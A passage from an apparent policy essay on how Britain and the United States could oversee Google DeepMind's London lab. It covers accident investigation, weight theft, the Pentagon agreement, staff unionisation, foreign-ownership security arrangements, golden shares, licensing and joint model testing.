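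British police can arrest the engineer if they suspect her, but she can refuse to answer questions, and they generally can't force a witness to talk. The FBI can't question anyone in London without British consent, so it would use the legal assistance treaty between the two countries. An American court can summon American citizens on the lab's staff. The parent company's lawyers don't need a treaty and will probably interview the staff first. They may then claim that their notes are confidential legal advice.

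Someone who copies the weights does not commit theft under English law, which doesn't treat information as property. Prosecutors could instead charge them with unauthorised access to a computer or, if they worked for a foreign state, with obtaining trade secrets under the National Security Act 2023, an offence that carries up to 14 years in prison. The United States could prosecute under its own trade secrets law if part of the crime took place there. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China, but he was easy to arrest because he was in California.

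**Who can sue.** The company that owns the weights can sue the thief, if the thief can be found, and can ask an English court to stop others from using the copy. Someone later harmed by the stolen model might sue the lab or its parent for poor security, but English courts rarely hold people liable for what criminals do with property those people failed to guard. In 1987 the House of Lords held that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable when vandals set fire to it and the flames spread next door. An exception covers people who create a source of danger, and a claimant would argue that a model able to attack computer systems is such a source. No English court has decided whether the exception applies to an AI model.

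### How aviation divides the work

Air accidents also involve several countries, and governments agreed long ago on who does what. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the one where the airline is based. Each can appoint an accredited representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings over blame are separate.

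When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, French specialists read the flight recorders, and the United States took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft there. The Americans had seen the evidence but could not veto the final report. They disagreed with parts of it and published their objections.

If a DeepMind model caused an accident in Brazil, Britain would resemble the country of design in an air accident, and the United States the country of the operator. Under rules like Annex 13, Britain would have a right to see the evidence, and Brazil would have a right to British and American help. At present, Britain and Brazil would both have to ask, as Canada did.

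The comparison works less well for the stolen weights. A crash has a location, but the theft involved an office in Britain, a server in Norway and an owner in the United States, and each government could claim to lead the investigation. Sharing evidence is also riskier than in a crash, because an investigator with full access to a model could copy it. The United States cut off even Anthropic's own foreign employees from two models in June 2026, so it probably wouldn't let a foreign investigator see the weights of a similar one. It might share logs and test results, which would be enough to explain most accidents.

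## What safeguards can limit a foreign parent's control?

Annex 13 helps only after a crash. A lab can also try to limit its parent's control in advance. Its best chance is before the sale, while the founders still own something the buyer wants. DeepMind's founders tried this in 2014.

### What DeepMind asked for

Besides the money, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained Google's promises to set up an ethics board and to keep the lab's work away from military and intelligence agencies. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab until June 2026, quotes Hassabis's description of the second promise in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes".

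DeepMind declined to name the members of the ethics board, so outsiders could not judge whether it did anything. The military promise was hard to enforce. Neither company has published the sale agreement, but normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Here that would mean the sellers, and the ones who cared most about the promise now worked for Google. Britain had no rights under the agreement. The wording also became harder to apply after the 2023 merger with Google Brain, because it was hard to say which technology had "come out of" DeepMind.

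Hassabis then sought legal independence. When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, he wanted DeepMind to become a separate company in the group, as Google's self-driving car unit later did. Alphabet's executives objected that AI was too strategically important to let go and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, the lab's leaders told staff that they planned to break away anyway. They wanted a semi-independent board to oversee the lab. Google refused in 2021.

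Google had a fair case, since it was paying for the lab and had bought it in order to use its work. A new legal structure probably wouldn't have made DeepMind independent in practice either, because the lab would still have needed Google's money and computers. In November 2023, the non-profit board that legally controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

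Hassabis concluded that personal trust and a seat at the table would do more than a formal structure, arguing that a board set up to oversee the lab would probably fail to act well in a crisis. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) argues that a person at the table faces the same pressure, while owning shares in the company and having friends among the people he would have to oppose.

### The Pentagon agreement

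In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind and its founders also signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance prohibitions from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He said that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. He also maintained that the principles had not really changed, since the company would still ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that a company that decides case by case has not committed itself to anything.

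The new policy soon mattered. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to turn down classified work. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed a classified agreement. According to Turner, the agreement says the Pentagon "should not" use the models in certain ways, which is not binding.

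A Google spokesperson, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*, said the company remained committed to keeping AI out of "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal checks can block a project that is plainly about weapons. These checks are much less useful when a customer buys a general model and does not have to disclose what it uses the model for.

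Google had good commercial reasons to sign, because the government had just punished a competitor for refusing. The main problem with a promise made to a lab is that the parent has to keep it under pressure to break it from its own government, which has far more power over the company than the lab does.

Turner had tried to get better terms with a 25-page framework for a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could have delayed a contract by up to ten days but not vetoed it. If management overrode its advice, all the company's AI employees would have learned of it in a yearly report. Management could have dissolved the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

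The framework seems well designed to constrain a company that might want to abandon it quietly. But Google's chief scientist would have appointed the review body, and Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, who had publicly opposed autonomous weapons. Dean left Google in August 2026, for reasons he has not publicly linked to the Pentagon. Google would then have chosen his successor, who would have appointed the reviewers.

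### What the staff can do

Research on knowledge transfer suggests that the parent needs the lab's researchers, so they may have more power over it than a contract does. Turner reproduces a New York Times report from March 2026 in which people familiar with the talks said that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. The officials remembered that staff protests had made Google drop a military contract in 2018, and had noticed that Google researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Their reluctance did not stop the deal, but it suggests that a customer takes the possibility of a staff revolt seriously.

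London employees have since tried to organise. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would require management to negotiate with the union. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists their demands, including an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They also want Google to restore its commitment on weapons and surveillance. Unite, another large British union, joined the request.

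A Google spokesperson said the company would not voluntarily recognise the unions for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, but offered talks through ACAS, the state-backed conciliation service (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to impose recognition.

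Parliament recently helped the campaign by passing a law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces. In November, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). On 1 December, with a ballot on recognition approaching, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of London staff it would cover at 1,200. A simple majority of those voting would be enough to win recognition.

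Winning the ballot may not get the staff what they want. Google argues that it would have to negotiate only over things like hours and holiday pay, not over which customers it serves. That is broadly right for compulsory recognition, which British law limits to pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, but the union would have to persuade it, and striking to do so would be risky. The law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions, and a court might decide that a strike against the Pentagon agreement was political.

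If Google granted a right to refuse projects, an engineer could decline to work on a drone. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes a harder case. Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, and resigned over the American and Israeli military contracts. Anyone who improves Gemini improves it for the Pentagon too, so a right to refuse would protect a researcher's conscience only if she could refuse to work on the company's main product.

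Google could also respond by giving the disputed work to people in California, where the Alphabet Workers Union has existed since 2021 without formal recognition. This would take time, and Google might lose some of its London researchers. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, reports that DeepMind worries a lot about losing staff and has had no layoffs in years. On the evidence so far, staff can make a decision harder for Google to carry out but cannot prevent one that it badly wants.

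### How the United States limits foreign owners

A government can impose limits that a lab could not negotiate. The United States has done this for decades with defence contractors owned by foreign companies. The British company BAE Systems, for example, has a large American subsidiary that does classified work.

An American company needs a facility clearance before it can see classified information, and a government customer has to sponsor it. The company discloses its foreign ties on a standard form, starting with any foreign holding of 5% or more of its voting shares. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then considers how much power the foreign owner has, how sensitive the work is, and whether the owner's country has a record of spying on the United States. If the risk is manageable, the company and its owner accept one of these arrangements:

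| Arrangement | When DCSA uses it | Who runs the company | What the foreign owner can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot appoint a director | The ordinary board, which formally shuts the owner out of classified work | What any shareholder sees |
| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint directors but does not control the company | The ordinary board, plus at least one approved American outsider | Unclassified business, through its director |
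| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | A board on which approved American outsiders outnumber the owner's directors | Unclassified business, within export control limits |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company and the work is very sensitive | American proxy holders, who vote the owner's shares | Financial results and little else |
| Voting trust | As for a proxy agreement | American trustees, who legally hold the shares | Much the same |

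Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few large decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or putting it into bankruptcy, but has no say in how the company does its work. A special security agreement restricts the owner less, so the government traditionally had to find that giving such a company access to the most sensitive material, such as top secret information, was in the national interest. Congress has waived this step for some companies with British, Canadian or Australian owners.

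Security procedures matter as much as the board. A committee of directors with security clearances supervises the classified work. Staff need approval to visit the parent, and the company has to log and monitor calls and emails with it. If the company uses the parent's payroll or computer systems, it needs a plan to prevent unauthorized access through them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency meets with the directors each year to review breaches.

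Britain could copy this and require British proxy holders to run the London lab, with the power to refuse to send models or training methods to California. But a defence contractor can usually keep its secret work in one building and sell the parent's other products from another, whereas a frontier lab's most sensitive assets, its weights and training code, are exactly what the parent pays for. Google would have little reason to spend £1 billion a year on staff whose work it could not use. It would probably stop paying and offer the best of them jobs in Mountain View, which the proxy holders could not stop them from accepting.

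A special security agreement looks more practical because it would let most of the sharing continue, but it would be hard to supervise. Logging would add almost no expense, since the code repository already records who changed what, but no committee could read thousands of changes a day and work out which ones gave away something important. The outside directors would do better with a short list of duties, such as preserving test results, controlling any work for the British government, and telling ministers if the parent ordered staff to hide an incident. The lab would then face some delay and a few difficult board meetings. Google could still move sensitive projects out of London, but the outside directors would know and could object.

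None of these arrangements applied to Google's Pentagon agreement, because Google is American. So foreign researchers in London can help build a model for classified use, but only people with clearances can find out what the Pentagon does with it.

### How bank supervisors share a group

Banks with branches in many countries raise a similar problem, and supervisors have worked on it since the 1970s. Under the Basel Committee's agreements, the home supervisor oversees the whole group worldwide, while the host supervisor oversees the local business, especially whether it has enough cash to pay its customers. The two exchange information, and the main supervisors of a large bank meet in a "college".

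The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) got around an early version of this system. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, and its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers worked in London. Luxembourg was nominally the home country, but nearly all the business took place elsewhere, and Luxembourg's small regulator could not keep track of it. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. A college of supervisors began meeting in 1988, but still nobody supervised the whole group. In 1990 the bank moved its headquarters and many of its records to Abu Dhabi, home of its main shareholders. Auditors eventually reported large-scale fraud to the Bank of England, and regulators shut BCCI down in July 1991.

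The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards:

- A capable home authority must supervise every international bank as a whole group.
- A bank needs the consent of both its home and host supervisors before it opens abroad.
- The home supervisor must be able to get information from the foreign offices.
- If a host decides that a bank does not meet these standards, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

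The United States passed a similar law in 1991, and a 1995 EU directive required a bank to have its head office in the country where it was registered.

DeepMind's structure is somewhat like BCCI's, though its conduct is not. It has a registered company in London, machines elsewhere and its most important managers in California. Under rules like those of 1992, Britain could ask whether the United States supervises Alphabet's AI work as a whole. The United States currently does not, since the federal scheme for showing models to the government is voluntary. Britain could then attach its own conditions to the lab until that changed. Both governments would also have to receive information, Britain about the group's models and Washington about the London lab.

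The lab would mostly have to write reports and attend meetings, which banks manage to do. But the parent could avoid the conditions much more easily than a bank could. A bank that wants British depositors has to satisfy British regulators, while Google can sell Gemini in Britain without doing any research there. If the conditions became a nuisance, Google could close the lab and keep its British customers. Supervisors also know roughly what to measure in a bank, such as its capital and bad loans, but there is no equivalent yet for the danger of a model.

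After the Bank of England went along with BCCI's move to Abu Dhabi, it had more trouble reaching the people and papers it needed. A host country that waits until it is worried to set safeguards may likewise find that the managers have already left.

### Golden shares and promises at purchase

A golden share gives a government a veto over specified company decisions, however little money it has invested. The American government took one when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. It lets the president block plans to move the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, reincorporate abroad, or transfer production and jobs overseas. China uses a similar arrangement. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

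Governments may now want such stakes in AI labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in June 2026 President Trump took an interest in public ownership stakes, after his administration had bought into the chipmaker Intel. The article predicts that the United States will stop short of a takeover and treat the labs more like defence contractors, which stay private but depend on government and report to it. It also argues that seizing a lab would gain China little, because the state already has many ways to steer companies, and that doing so might drive away the researchers.

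A British golden share in DeepMind would have to carry rights over the Google company that employs the staff as well as over DeepMind Technologies. It would also have to cover decisions about who leads the research and where, because a research team, unlike a steel mill, can move to California quietly, one person at a time, and a minister would find it hard to justify vetoing individual transfers. Buyers would pay less for a lab subject to a government veto, and founders might register their next start-up in another country.

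A simpler safeguard is an undertaking, a promise the buyer makes at purchase. Britain became more careful about these after the American food company Kraft took over Cadbury in 2010. Kraft had said it expected to keep a Cadbury chocolate factory near Bristol open, but announced its closure days after winning control. Since 2015, bidders for British public companies have been able to give undertakings that the Takeover Panel can enforce in court. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, did this when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, promising to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and to double the British workforce within five years.

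The promises expired in September 2021, and in March 2022 Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. Five years is probably as long as anyone could expect such an undertaking to last, since few buyers would accept permanent limits. But a five-year undertaking from the 2014 sale of DeepMind would have expired in 2019, before the lab's most valuable years. The Takeover Panel's rules also generally don't cover private companies, as DeepMind was, so a minister would have to impose the promises through investment screening.

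A promise about jobs can also fail to keep control in the host country. Google is buying another building in London, and it would have met any sensible target for staff numbers there while moving control of Gemini to California. A useful undertaking would cover the people who run training and approve releases, or give the host country a right to test the models. Google would probably have accepted a testing right in 2014, when it would have imposed no burden. It would have been much less willing to accept restrictions on where its managers live, and a buyer determined to escape those restrictions could leave the managers in London and give their decisions to others.

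### Licences and joint testing

A government could instead require a licence for large training runs on its territory. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes a newer proposal by Hassabis for a standards body within the American government that would cover any company making a frontier model. He compares it to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers.

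A licence lets officials set conditions before the model exists, such as security for the weights or access for testers. It also delays the lab, which is a serious disadvantage when a competitor may release something better next month. Like any British law on development, the licence would have to depend on where people direct the training run, so Google could avoid it by having someone in Mountain View start it. Hassabis's version avoids this problem by regulating companies, including their foreign labs, but it would put the power in Washington. Britain would benefit only if the Americans agreed to share what they learned.

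Joint testing is less demanding for everyone involved. In late 2024 the British and American AI institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Each could bring its own specialists, and neither had to trust the other's results. The lab provides some staff time and a few weeks of early access, and accepts a small risk of a government leak, but it goes through one round of tests instead of two. A company can still avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal or by submitting a version that differs from the one its own staff use.

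The home government can also end the arrangement. The Cairo Review notes that the US Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing scheme, but soon took it down. As worded, the export order of June 2026 covered every foreign person in the world, including the British institute's testers. An agreement between the institutes would therefore need an exemption from such orders, which Washington could also withdraw.

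Britain could gain access to DeepMind's models without an agreement with Washington, because the company's researchers use them in London. Parliament could require their employer to let AISI test any frontier model that its British staff can use, through the same accounts and with the same tools, whether or not the company plans to release it. Google could avoid this duty by cutting its London researchers off from its best models, but it would then lose most of the reason for employing them.
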